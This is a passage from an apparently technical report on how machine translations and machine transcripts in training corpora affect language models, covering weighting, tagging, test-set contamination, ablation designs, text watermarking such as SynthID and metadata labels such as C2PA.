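Token weights recovered 64% to 99% of the lost accuracy, and utterance weights recovered 28% to 37%. The test favours the method because random errors are easier for a teacher model to detect than a real recogniser's consistent mistakes, and because this teacher was also trained on another 10,000 hours of similar videos without added errors.

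A second experiment used real machine errors. A model trained on 100 hours of human-transcribed audiobooks transcribed another 860 hours. A new model was then trained on the result, and this cycle ran for five rounds. On the harder of two test sets, the final word error rate was 16.2% without weights, 14.6% with utterance weights and 10.1% with token weights. With human transcripts for all the audio it was 6.1%, so token weights closed about 60% of the gap.

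The method requires audio. A builder with only text could use a language model's probabilities as weights, but these would keep an error like "fifty days", which is probable English, and suppress a rare term like the name of an unusual sheep disease.

### Tagging

Tagging comes from back-translation, which uses machine translations only as a system's input. By 2018 researchers had found that back-translation worked better if they deleted, blanked out and shuffled words in the input. They thought this helped by making the input more varied.

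Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) showed in *Tagged Back-Translation* that the main effect of adding noise to back-translated sentences was to mark them as synthetic. They instead left the sentences intact and put a reserved marker in front of each synthetic one. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English.

| Training data | Into German | Into Romanian | Into French |
|---|---|---|---|
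| Human translation pairs only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With damaged back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

In French, the same synthetic data hurt results without a tag and improved them with one, although Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once and suspected a fault in it. A further German experiment supports their explanation. When they damaged the human pairs as well, so that damage no longer identified the synthetic ones, the score fell to 32.1, and adding the tag raised it to 33.5.

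When Caswell and colleagues added the tag to ordinary English sentences given to the finished system, the German translations scored 2.9 points lower and copied more words from the English, as the back-translated data did. The system had learned a machine-like style and linked it to the tag. Tagging is attractive for a pretraining corpus mainly because a model could learn facts from machine-translated pages and still write like the untagged ones.

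Tagging works less well when the system learns to write the machine text, as it does with a pretraining corpus. Caswell and colleagues tried tagging pairs with machine-translated targets and found no substantial difference, and often a loss of about 0.2 points. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) reports a small, statistically insignificant gain from tagging synthetic targets. General language models are much larger and learn from more varied text, so tags might work better for them, but a builder should test this before relying on it.

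More specific tags may help. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for 200 languages, compares no tags, a single tag, and separate tags for sentence pairs found on the web and for back-translations from each of two kinds of system. The results suggest that a single tag helps and that separate tags help more. But Caswell and colleagues found no benefit from tagging news articles by year. Separate tags for machine transcripts and machine translations seem worth trying, because the two have different faults.

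Training on synthetic text first and human text afterwards can partly replace tagging. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) describes a translation system trained in this order that beat tagging by 0.82 BLEU points on English–German. Velasco and Roque recommend the same order for language models with little native text. The builder still has to know which text is synthetic, but doesn't need to add tags to the training data.

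### Separate outputs for subtitles and transcripts

A stronger form of tagging gives each kind of text its own part of the model. Poncelet and Van hamme (2025), in *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling*, did this for Flemish, the Dutch spoken in Belgium. They had 240 hours of speech with word-for-word transcripts and up to 14,000 hours of subtitled recordings from the public broadcaster, and they compared designs using sets of 720 and 2,000 subtitled hours. People wrote these subtitles, but they differ from the speech in ways that can make a speech recogniser trained on them less accurate. Subtitlers shorten sentences, drop hesitations and turn dialect into standard Dutch, such as writing *sinaasappel* (orange) when the speaker said *appelsien*.

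Their best models have a shared encoder that processes all the audio and two decoders, one for transcripts and one for subtitles. The transcript decoder is never trained to produce subtitles. Some versions add a small second encoder that adapts the audio features for subtitling. The table gives the WER of the word-for-word output on a mixture of speech types and on television.

| Use of the subtitles | Mixed speech, 720 hours of subtitles | Television, 720 hours | Mixed speech, 2,000 hours | Television, 2,000 hours |
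|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 10.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| As if they were transcripts | 13.7% | 30.3% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| One decoder with a tag | 9.4% | 21.0% | 8.5% | 16.8% |
| Two decoders | 10.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Two decoders and a second encoder | 8.8% | 9.9% | 8.3% | 9.7% |

The single decoder with a tag did well on mixed speech, but on television it did worse than a model that used no subtitles. Poncelet and Van hamme suspect that it learned to tell the two datasets apart and kept producing subtitle-like text for television audio even when it was given the transcript tag. Tags in a text corpus could fail in the same way. If nearly all the tagged Spanish pages are listicles and nearly all the untagged ones are news, a model may write machine-like Spanish whenever someone asks for a list.

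Separating the outputs also made filtering unnecessary. When the model treated subtitles as transcripts, keeping only the 270 of the 2,000 hours of subtitles that best matched a recogniser's output reduced the WER on television from 94.2% to 11.1%. The same strict filter raised the WER from 11.6% to 11.9% when the model had two decoders and a second encoder, in a slightly different set-up from the one in the table. A lighter filter that kept 1,200 hours lowered it from 11.6% to 11.2%, but light filtering of the 720-hour set made the results slightly worse.

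Poncelet and Van hamme knew where every subtitle came from, but the builder of a web corpus would first have to sort the text by origin. A speech recogniser's wrong words may also damage a shared encoder more than a subtitler's deliberate shortening does.

### Replacing the text

A new machine transcript is useful if it draws on something the old one lacked. In *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran three recognisers over the same audio and marked where they disagreed. A language model that accepts audio then used the recording to correct the marked text. If the speaker said "fifteen" but two of the recognisers output "fifty", a vote would choose "fifty", but the language model could still get it right from the sound.

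On a large set of customer service conversations, a rule-based procedure for combining the three outputs had a WER of 14.4%, and the language model reduced it to 9.3%. Prakash and colleagues then trained new recognisers on the corrected machine transcripts. In all four business areas, these did slightly better than recognisers trained on human transcripts. In banking, for example, the WERs were 8.7% and 9.0%. The language model had first learned from 289 hours of human-transcribed conversations of the same kind, so this quality still depends on human transcription.

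Replacing subtitles with a model's own output achieved much less. A model has little to learn from text it could already produce. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) trained Whisper to turn Swiss German speech into written Standard German. In a test with 106 hours of television, Akeret corrected the subtitles' timing and replaced the subtitles with Whisper's own text wherever the two closely matched. Whisper's word error rate after this training was 26.49%, compared with 26.54% after training on the original subtitles.

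Some transcripts only need to be repaired. In another of Akeret's experiments, training on 81 hours of drama and documentary series raised the WER from 26.0% to 28.9%, which Akeret attributes to credits and sound descriptions in the subtitles. Deleting such lines takes far less work than transcribing the audio again.

Retranslating the adviser's page would not help unless somebody first corrected the English captions, because a better translation would still say "fifty days". Many other flagged pages started as low-quality advice articles, which no translation system can improve. The builder may therefore do better to translate different documents. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million GPU-hours to produce 2.2 trillion tokens with their larger translation models, which is about 1.4 GPU-hours per million tokens. They also used small dedicated translation systems, which are much faster.

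*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes some useful precautions. For 12 of the 22 languages, the developers translated whole documents of up to 4,096 tokens, so that the translator had the context around each paragraph. They instructed it to leave code, formulas and web addresses unchanged, checked the output, and kept an identifier linking each translation to its source. Fresh translations still contain translationese, but a record like this lets the builder redo or remove them later.

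### Test sets with the same faults

A builder comparing these options needs a test, and a flawed test can favour the wrong option. Suppose a speech benchmark uses the farmers' association's captions as its reference transcript. A recogniser that correctly outputs "You can't put the ewes back on that field for fifteen days" differs from the reference in two of twelve words and gets a WER of 17%, while one that repeats both caption errors gets 0%. Post-edited translations used as references cause a milder version of this problem. They keep much of the machine draft's wording, so a system that produces similar wording tends to score higher than an equally good one that uses different wording.

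The choice of test can change which model scores higher, as it did for Yiddish. Katz and colleagues had no native Yiddish tests of general language understanding, so 3 of their 14 tests are machine translations of existing datasets. On those three, Qwen3, a general model from Alibaba, averages 53.4, compared with 48.1 for the model trained on verified Yiddish. On the other eleven, Qwen3 averages 55.0 and the Yiddish model 66.6. A builder with only the translated tests would choose Qwen3, which writes much worse Yiddish.

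These scores don't prove that the translated wording helped Qwen3, which may simply be better at reasoning. Most of its lead comes from a test of recognising paraphrases, where it scored 75.2 and the Yiddish model scored 62.9. On a test of common-sense reasoning with two answers per question, no model scored above 50.3, so none could be distinguished from guessing.

For translation, Katz and colleagues built a better test from 5,287 Yiddish-English sentence pairs. Native speakers wrote the Yiddish for a newspaper and a journal of Yiddish studies, and scholars and professional translators produced the English. Katz and colleagues also kept every source document out of the training corpus.

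Without that last precaution, a weaker recogniser can score better than a stronger one, as Akeret's study shows. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 25.7% on 200 clips from a Swiss German test set. After Akeret trained it on the test set itself, with no other Swiss German data, its WER fell to 13.9%. Akeret's strongest model, which had already been trained on 1,367 hours of Swiss German, reached only 20.9% after the same training. Akeret also notes that the documentation of one published system, with a WER of 17.5%, lists this test set among its training data.

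Akeret concludes that the benchmark mostly measures whether a system matches the benchmark's own conventions. The experiment can't separate this from memorisation of the sentences, but other evidence supports it. The test's creators showed speakers Standard German sentences to say in dialect, so the recordings keep much of the Standard German word order and phrasing. This puts a model trained on natural conversation at a disadvantage. A rule-based program attributed about 14 points of the best model's 25.6% WER to genuine errors and about 11 to acceptable differences, such as *hat gemacht* instead of *machte* for "did". In a hand check of 60 clips, the program, if anything, overcounted genuine errors.

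Translated benchmarks also resemble translated training data in subject. Idahl and colleagues compared benchmark questions with documents from two corpora. For most benchmarks, the documents closest in meaning included more translated ones than native ones. The researchers recommend using translated benchmarks only alongside tests that people wrote in the language.

### An English corpus with ample native text

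A hypothetical English corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, of which 40 billion, or 4%, are machine-translated. A training run will use 500 billion tokens from the corpus. The builder uses site-level signs first and then a classifier, which together flag 30 billion tokens, 27 billion of them correctly.

Removing the flagged text leaves 970 billion tokens and reduces the share of machine translation from 4% to 1.3%. It also removes 3 billion tokens of human text, or 0.3% of the total. The run still has almost twice as much text as it needs, so removal is the best choice. The builder should read a sample of the removed human text, though, because it could include most of one bilingual newspaper's output.

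Machine transcripts in the same corpus need a separate decision because they may contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. The builder can keep most of them, remove those full of repeated phrases or nonsense, and transcribe recordings again if they are still online.

A developer can test the decision to remove translations with an ablation, which means training otherwise identical models on different versions of the data. Each model should train on the same number of tokens, say 100 billion, with machine translation making up 1.3%, 4% or 30% and human text on similar subjects the rest. The 30% version is useful because the difference in results between 1.3% and 4% may be smaller than the chance variation between runs. Three runs of each version would show how large that variation is. If even 30% does no measurable harm, the developer can stop filtering out translations.

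The test text should be native English of verified origin that is absent from the training data. It should give three separate scores, because an average can hide a loss in one of them:

- **Fluency:** Native speakers compare two models' continuations of the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which. With 400 judgements per pair of models, the margin of error is about five percentage points.
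- **Rare words:** The developer measures how well each model predicts idioms and uncommon words. Katz and colleagues did something similar in Yiddish. When the human translation of a sentence contained a word of Hebrew origin, their model produced a matching one in 52.4% of cases and the original Llama in 16.0%.
- **Factual fidelity:** The developer collects statements that a machine transcript or translation in the corpus got wrong, such as "fifty days" for "fifteen days", and checks whether each model gives the correct version a higher probability.

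### A small language that would lose a third of its data

Suppose a language's corpus has 300 million tokens, and a detector flags 100 million of them. If 90 million of the flagged tokens are machine-translated and the detector missed another 20 million, removing the flagged text would reduce the share of machine translation from 37% to 10%, but it would also delete a third of the corpus.

A speaker of the language should first read a few hundred of the flagged pages. In the Yiddish part of mC4, suspected translations made up almost a third of the pages, but most of the sites were spam, so deleting those pages would lose little. Understandable translations of news or health advice are more worth keeping.

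After removing the spam and the incomprehensible pages, the builder should probably train on the remaining flagged text first and finish with the unflagged text. A similar order worked for Velasco and Roque, although their translations were not unlabelled web pages. If a good translation system exists for the language, replacing the flagged text with fresh translations is also feasible. At the rate for Idahl and colleagues' larger models, producing 100 million tokens of translation would take about 140 GPU-hours. New native text would be better still. Katz and colleagues' verified corpus has about three times as many words as the Yiddish part of mC4.

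The ablation could continue the training of an existing multilingual model on 1.2 billion tokens of the language. Since the corpus is so small, the model would see each text several times:

| Version | Flagged text | Unflagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | None | 200 million tokens, six times |
| Keep | 100 million tokens, four times | 200 million tokens, four times |
| Keep with a tag | 100 million tokens, four times | 200 million tokens, four times |
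| Flagged text first | 100 million tokens, twice | 200 million tokens, five times |
| Replace | 100 million tokens of fresh translations, four times | 200 million tokens, four times |

Katz and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 5.7 billion tokens in about 207 GPU-hours. At that rate, three runs of each of the five versions would take roughly 650 GPU-hours.

The three scores are the same as for English, but native test text may be hard to find, so speakers may have to write some. Velasco and Roque advise developers with a limited budget for labelled training examples to save native speakers' work for culturally specific tasks, such as recognising toxic language. The same advice makes sense for tests, because translated examples are least trustworthy for those tasks.

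If the "remove" version does better on fluency and rare words and no worse on facts, the builder should delete the flagged third. If it does better on fluency but worse on facts, the choice depends on what the model is for. The builder could keep the translations for a model that answers farmers' questions, but should probably remove them for one that helps people write schoolbooks.

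## Watermarking translations and transcripts

Tagging, down-weighting or removing machine text requires identifying it first. A translation service could make that easy by watermarking its output so that a detector can recognise it later. The watermark is in the words themselves, so it survives text extraction, unlike small print or a metadata field. Google researchers tested the idea in 2011, hoping to keep the company's own translations out of its training data.

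### Choosing among candidate translations

In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues looked for the code of translation plug-ins in pairs of translated web documents of the kind used to train translation systems. Plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the Tagalog–English material, 44.5% of the Hindi–English and 41.9% of the Galician–English, the three language pairs with the highest shares.

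Translation systems of the time ranked many candidate translations of each sentence, and the best few were often about equally good. The watermark makes use of that choice:

1. The system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. A secret hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking string of 0s and 1s, converts each candidate into bits.
3. The system publishes a candidate with an unusually high share of 1s, as long as it is nearly as good as the top-ranked one.

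The detector hashes every sentence of a document and counts the 1s. In text from any other source, about half the bits should be 1s. Suppose a page has 30 sentences and each gives 8 bits, for a total of 240. A human translation would have about 120 ones, and fewer than 5% of human translations of that length would reach 134. If the system always chose whichever of two candidate sentences hashed to more 1s, the page would have about 144.

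Venugopal and colleagues accepted a quality loss of 0.2 BLEU points. With that loss, they detected 85% of the watermarked French text, measured in words, and over 90% of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They set the test to flag about 5% of unmarked text by mistake, and the actual rates were between 1.8% and 5.6%.

In this version, changing a single word changes the whole sentence's bits. The researchers therefore tried hashing every run of three to five words, so that an edit affects only the runs containing the edited word, but detection of French fell to 77%. Hashing single words failed because a few common words make up so much of any text. If "the" happens to hash to mostly 1s, almost every English document looks watermarked.

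The hash depends only on the published text, so the detector still works after the translation system has improved. But Google could have used it only to find its own translations. Venugopal and colleagues tested the method offline and didn't state whether Google Translate ever adopted it.

### Token-level watermarks

Newer systems write one token at a time, which allows a watermark to influence each token. The standard method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

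1. Before each token, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured part and the rest.
2. It adds a small bonus to the model's scores for the favoured tokens.
3. The model then picks a token as usual. If several are about equally likely, the bonus usually decides. If one is almost certain, the bonus makes no difference.
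4. A detector with the key repeats the splits and counts how many tokens in the text are favoured.

If *g* is the favoured share of the vocabulary and *T* is the length of the text in tokens, an unmarked text should contain about *gT* favoured tokens. The detector measures how far the count is above that:

*z* = (favoured tokens − *gT*) / √(*T* × *g* × (1 − *g*))

About three in 100,000 unmarked texts have a *z* above 4. Among 900,000 human documents, that would be about 30 false alarms, whereas the classifier in the earlier filtering example wrongly flagged 216,000. The low rate depends on counting each repeated word sequence only once. Otherwise, a human text that mentions "Barack Obama" fifty times could look watermarked because the watermark happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack".

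Kirchenbauer and colleagues set *g* to 0.5 and had a model continue news articles for 200 tokens. An average of 159.5 tokens per text were favoured, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed had predictable wording. In one, the model reproduced a sports interview it had apparently memorised, and *z* was −1.1.

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, chooses each token through what Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, calls a keyed tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token according to its own probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a random-looking score, and the candidates compete in pairs until one is left. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have higher scores than chance would produce. If one token has a probability of 99%, it fills nearly every place in the tournament and wins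 whatever its score.

Google served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

### Freedom of wording

Both methods can work only where the wording can vary. Someone writing an essay about grazing can start the next sentence in hundreds of ways. Someone translating "at the end of the day, it's your flock" has a few good options for the opening phrase, such as *a fin de cuentas* and *al final del día*. Someone transcribing the sentence has almost no choice, because the adviser has already chosen the words.

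The following example shows how much this matters. It assumes that *g* is 0.5, that 80% of tokens are favoured where the wording is free, and that half are favoured elsewhere. The shares of tokens with free wording are also assumptions.

| Text | Assumed share of free positions | Favoured tokens in 200 | *z* for 200 tokens | Tokens needed for *z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | One half | 130 | 4.2 | 180 |
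| Translation | One fifth | 112 | 1.7 | 1,100 |
| Transcript | One twentieth | 103 | 0.4 | 18,000 |

Halving the free share quadruples the length needed. At these lengths, the average *z* is 4, so about half of such texts would fall just below the threshold.

The adviser's talk has 5,000 words, or perhaps 6,500 tokens. A watermark in a translation of it would be easy to detect, with a *z* of nearly 10, but a watermark in a transcript would reach only 2.4. A corpus builder could detect a watermark in transcripts by pooling three talks from the same website, if one system had transcribed them all.

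The essay row is pessimistic. In the news experiment, almost 80% of all tokens were favoured, as if every position had been free. No one seems to have directly measured the free share for translations. The closest evidence comes from *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026). With detectors set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, the token-level method caught 92% of open-ended texts but only 11% of German–English translations of eight to ten sentences.

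If those translations averaged about 250 tokens and the mark was as strong as in the example, the 11% detection rate corresponds to a free share of a little over a tenth, about half the assumed value. A translation would then need over 3,000 tokens instead of 1,100. This estimate is rough because a weaker mark combined with a larger free share could produce the same detection rate.

Watermarking could also introduce errors into transcripts. A speech recogniser may give "fifteen" and "fifty" similar probabilities because the audio is unclear. A token-level watermark would not distinguish this from a choice between equally correct words, so it could turn a correct "fifteen" into "fifty". A safe watermark for transcripts would have to be limited to choices such as "OK" or "okay", "15" or "fifteen", and comma placement, which later editing can easily standardise.

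SynthID-Text is also poorly suited to the way recognisers are usually run, because it needs tokens to be drawn at random. *Beyond WER* (2025) explains that Whisper typically uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable transcripts in progress and extends them step by step. Beam search doesn't draw tokens at random. The favoured-token method does work with beam search, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found it even more detectable there, but a transcript would still have too few free positions for it.

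Published research seems to contain no watermark for the output of speech recognition itself, but a transcript can carry a watermark over from the speech. *SSTMark* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a script so that its wording carries a watermark, then has a synthetic voice read it. The detector transcribes the recording and tests the transcript. A watermark found in a transcript may therefore show that a machine wrote the script, but not who or what transcribed it.

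### Quality and detection in translation experiments

A system can get around the shortage of free tokens by choosing among whole sentences, as Venugopal and colleagues did. SemStamp, an earlier sentence-level method, divides the space of possible meanings into allowed and forbidden regions and has the model rewrite each sentence until its meaning falls in an allowed region. This works for stories, but all good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall in the same region. If that region is forbidden, the system must publish either a poor translation or an unmarked one.

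Le and colleagues' own method, SeqMark, first samples 50 likely translations of the sentence. It represents each as a list of numbers and subtracts the average, which removes their shared meaning and leaves only the small differences. It then uses those differences to divide the translations into allowed and forbidden groups, so that at least one good translation is nearly always allowed.

| Method | Translated paragraphs detected | Open-ended texts detected | Translation quality (COMET) |
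|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | | | 87.1 |
| Token-level | 11% | 92% | 87.7 |
| SemStamp | 30% | 91% | 87.5 |
| SeqMark | 100% | 94% | 87.7 |

None of the methods reduced the quality score. SeqMark is much less reliable on single sentences, where 23% of the sentences it flagged were human translations.

It would also be hard to use on a web corpus. The detector has to reproduce the 50 samples, which requires the translation model and the text it translated. A faster version replaces the sampling with a small trained network, but that network also needs the source text. As with source-aware classifiers, the corpus builder may have to find that text first.

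Other experiments found higher detection rates or larger quality losses. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) tested a dedicated translation system, a small version of NLLB-200, in four directions between English, French and German. Detection was nearly perfect, with F1 scores of 98.7 to 99.4. Translation quality fell by an average of 1.3 BLEU points. About three-quarters of the total loss came from French–English, where the score fell from 37.9 to 34.0, while the English–German score did not fall. The strength of the mark and the length of the tested texts probably explain much of the difference from Le and colleagues' 11%. A stronger bonus makes the mark easier to detect but also makes the system more likely to choose a worse word.

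*Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) shows that a strong bonus for favoured tokens in the ordinary token-level method can severely damage translations. A version that used only as many favoured tokens as detection required scored about 30 BLEU points higher, close to unmarked translations. Le and colleagues object that readers can easily spot the marked words in this version's output.

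Watermarked translations scored higher than unmarked ones in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), which tested two language models that reason before they answer. One model's BLEU score rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Both scores are unusually low for German–English, so the increase is poor evidence that watermarking improves translation.

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) found large gaps in watermark detection between languages, and these gaps mostly followed language families. A provider that tests its detector on English therefore can't assume that it works as well on Finnish or Tamil.

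### Watermarks in current services

Some general language models now watermark their text, including translations. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models and states that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A detector still may not be able to find the mark, which Anthropic notes is sparser where there are fewer acceptable word choices.

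The company adopted the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, although the EU's guidelines generally exempt AI translations from the duty to mark, according to Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation*.

By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as watermarked. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the randomness settings, as translation companies often do. Savenkov, who heads one such company, writes in *What AI Watermarking Means for Automatic Translation* that translation systems run with little or no randomness and usually process segments of 20 to 60 tokens. In the worked example, a translated segment of 40 tokens would have a *z* of only 0.8. But a published page joins many segments, and a detector can count across all of them.

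Google's Gemini models also use SynthID. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* corrects an earlier reply and confirms that text from the Gemini API is watermarked. Yao (2025) announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that Google Translate would use Gemini's capabilities for text. Google Translate's output could therefore carry a watermark, but neither Google nor DeepL seems to have said publicly that its translation service uses one.

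OpenAI's watermarking focuses on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It is unclear whether any captioning service watermarks its transcripts.

Outsiders can't easily check such statements. Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking Claude thousands of times to write out a long number and then name one of four fruits. A watermark should make the preferred fruit depend on the digits just before it. For the model that Anthropic had described as watermarked, the preference shifted by up to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two presumably unmarked models.

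The result still counted as inconclusive under Desyatirikov's preset plan, because the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others. An unwatermarked open model also showed a shift of 0.59. But when Anthropic later added the watermark to the other two models, one developed a similar shift and refused no requests. The evidence therefore favours a real watermark but doesn't prove there is one.

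### Editing and further translation

A watermark stays in copied text and usually survives light editing. Thorough rewriting weakens or removes it, as does translation into another language, which replaces the words that carried the mark. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* warns that both can greatly reduce a detector's confidence.

A watermark therefore mostly identifies the last system to choose the wording. If Claude translated the adviser's page, the Spanish text would carry Claude's watermark, even though the adviser supplied the content and a different company's recogniser made the "fifty days" mistake. If another system that doesn't watermark its output then translated the Spanish into Icelandic, the Icelandic page would probably have no detectable watermark.

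Human transcripts polished by a machine are harder to classify. Anthropic explains that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the few words Claude changes. Heavier editing may leave a detectable watermark, but the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A rule that removes every watermarked document would therefore delete some careful human transcripts.

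### Traces in trained models

A watermark is a consistent pattern, so a model trained on watermarked text may learn it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested this with instructions and answers instead of translations. They had one language model generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, with and without a token-level watermark. They then fine-tuned a second model on mixtures that were 0% to 100% watermarked.

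The ordinary detector barely worked on the second model's output. Each split of the vocabulary depends on the preceding tokens, so a model can have learned the pattern only for word sequences that occurred in its watermarked training data. To recreate those contexts, Sander and colleagues fed the second model new watermarked text and recorded which token it ranked most likely at each position. They counted how many of these predictions were favoured tokens, over up to millions of tokens, skipping repeated sequences and any that the model could have copied from its input.

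The test detected the trace when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that the result was due to chance. This version of the test requires access to the model's predictions. For a model that outsiders can only query, at least 10% of the training text had to be watermarked for the trace to be detectable, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

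Traces of a watermark can survive later training. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a model trained on watermarked text and then on 2.94 million unmarked examples. The probability of getting the test result by chance rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to about 10⁻³⁶, which is weaker but still overwhelming evidence that the model learned from watermarked text.

Earlier experiments tested watermarks on translation itself. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) describes a service that consistently replaces certain words with synonyms. Translation models trained on its output picked up the same preferences, even when the translated texts came from a different domain. Across several kinds of text generation, the evidence was up to 12 orders of magnitude stronger than with Venugopal and colleagues' method, probably because a model can easily learn a preference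 for one synonym, while a hash of a whole sentence looks random. *CATER* (2022), which also used German–English translation, makes the choice of synonym depend on the surrounding words, so that outsiders are less likely to notice the preference.

The newer token-level marks probably leave fainter traces in translation models than in chatbots, because translation allows less freedom of wording. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that less freedom lowers the proportion of favoured tokens in the training text, which weakens the trace. Sentence-level marks are easier to find in translations, but they can make tests for such traces unreliable. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that if a system selects whole texts because they contain many favoured tokens, a model that was not trained on those texts may predict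 the same tokens because it writes similarly. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model had learned from them.

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a small dataset, so they don't show whether traces would be detectable after pretraining on trillions of tokens. One provider's watermarked translations would probably make up far less than 5% of an English corpus. They could make up more than 5% of the text in a low-resource language, but that language might be a tiny part of the model's training data.

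### Coverage

Only text produced after a system's operator adopts watermarking carries a watermark. Web archives contain almost three decades of earlier machine translation. Anyone can also run open systems such as NLLB-200, MADLAD-400 or Whisper without a watermark, and the plug-in on the farmers' site may well use one of them.

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 100,000 machine translations, of which 20,000 were made after the first services adopted watermarks. If watermarked systems produced half of those 20,000 and the detectors find 80% of the marks, the builder identifies 8,000 translations. Removing them reduces machine translation's share of the corpus only from 10% to 9.3%. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person translated a page.

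The builder would also need a detector from every provider, since each provider has its own key. In December 2026 Anthropic's detector was in a private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that had to check their own Claude output.

Even with such low coverage, the detected pages would be useful for testing other detectors. A builder can run a text classifier on 8,000 pages that almost certainly contain recent machine translation and measure how many it misses. This recall would apply only to translations by watermarked systems, so the builder would still need to test the classifier on older translations and output from open models.

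## Metadata labels and disclosure rules

Unlike a watermark, a metadata label doesn't depend on the wording, so even a twelve-word caption can have one. But the label is usually stored outside the text, so people and programs that copy only the words don't copy the label.

### Language tags

RFC 6497, a 2012 internet specification, extends language tags, such as the "es" in a page's "lang" attribute, to show what a text was made from. The source language follows the letter "t", and a field called "t0" indicates machine translation. The plug-in on the farmers' site could have labelled the Spanish page `lang="es-t-en-t0-und"`, which means Spanish, translated from English by an unspecified machine translator. Software that ignores the extension can still read the tag as Spanish, so adding it does little harm.

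People disagreed early on about whether the extension should cover translation. One participant in a 2012 mailing-list discussion wanted to limit it to changes of script, because no tag can explain why a translator preferred one word to another. Ewell, in *New extension for transformed languages*, agreed that tags have this limit but pointed out that the specification's introduction explicitly includes translated text. A corpus builder only needs to know that a machine translated the text, not the reasons for its wording.

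The introduction also mentions "transcribed" text, but the word probably means writing the sounds of one language in the script of another. The extension seems to have no field for speech recognition, so it couldn't label the adviser's English captions.

Few websites seem to use the metadata field for machine translation. Even if they did, FineWeb's language field would not show it, because a classifier assigns the language based on the text. A page machine-translated from English into Spanish would be labelled only "Spanish".

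### Caption files

YouTube stores its "ASR" label on its own site, so the label doesn't carry over when the text is copied elsewhere. The HTML element that adds a caption file to a web video also has a type, which can be one of five values: subtitles, captions, descriptions, chapters or metadata. These describe the track's purpose, so a stenographer's captions and Whisper's would both be labelled "captions".

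WebVTT, the usual format for caption files on the web, allows comments that begin with the word NOTE. Anyone can write "NOTE Generated by speech recognition" at the top of a file. The documentation of *c2pa-structured-text*, a software library, shows how to put a digitally signed label in the same place. Video players ignore these comments, and a program that converts captions to plain text normally drops them along with the timings. The farmers' association copied only the words, so it would have lost any such comment too.

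### Content credentials

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for recording how a file was made. The record, called a manifest, has a digital signature that reveals later tampering. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports three ways of attaching one to text:

- **Web pages:** The page's head section contains the manifest, or a link such as `<link rel="c2pa-manifest">` to a separate file.
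- **Structured files:** A comment contains a block between the lines "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" and "END C2PA MANIFEST", which holds the manifest or its address.
- **Plain text:** A row of invisible characters at the end of the text spells out the manifest.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally specify which version of the preceding character to display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a sequence of selectors can represent any file. The label is kept when someone copies the whole text, but not when they copy only a paragraph from the middle.

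Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that this use of the characters breaks the rules of the Unicode Standard. Unicode's technical committee had already discussed a similar proposal for two control characters that would declare AI involvement, and generally agreed that such information belongs in markup because invisible characters can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley accept that a label at the end of a text is unlikely to cause those particular problems.

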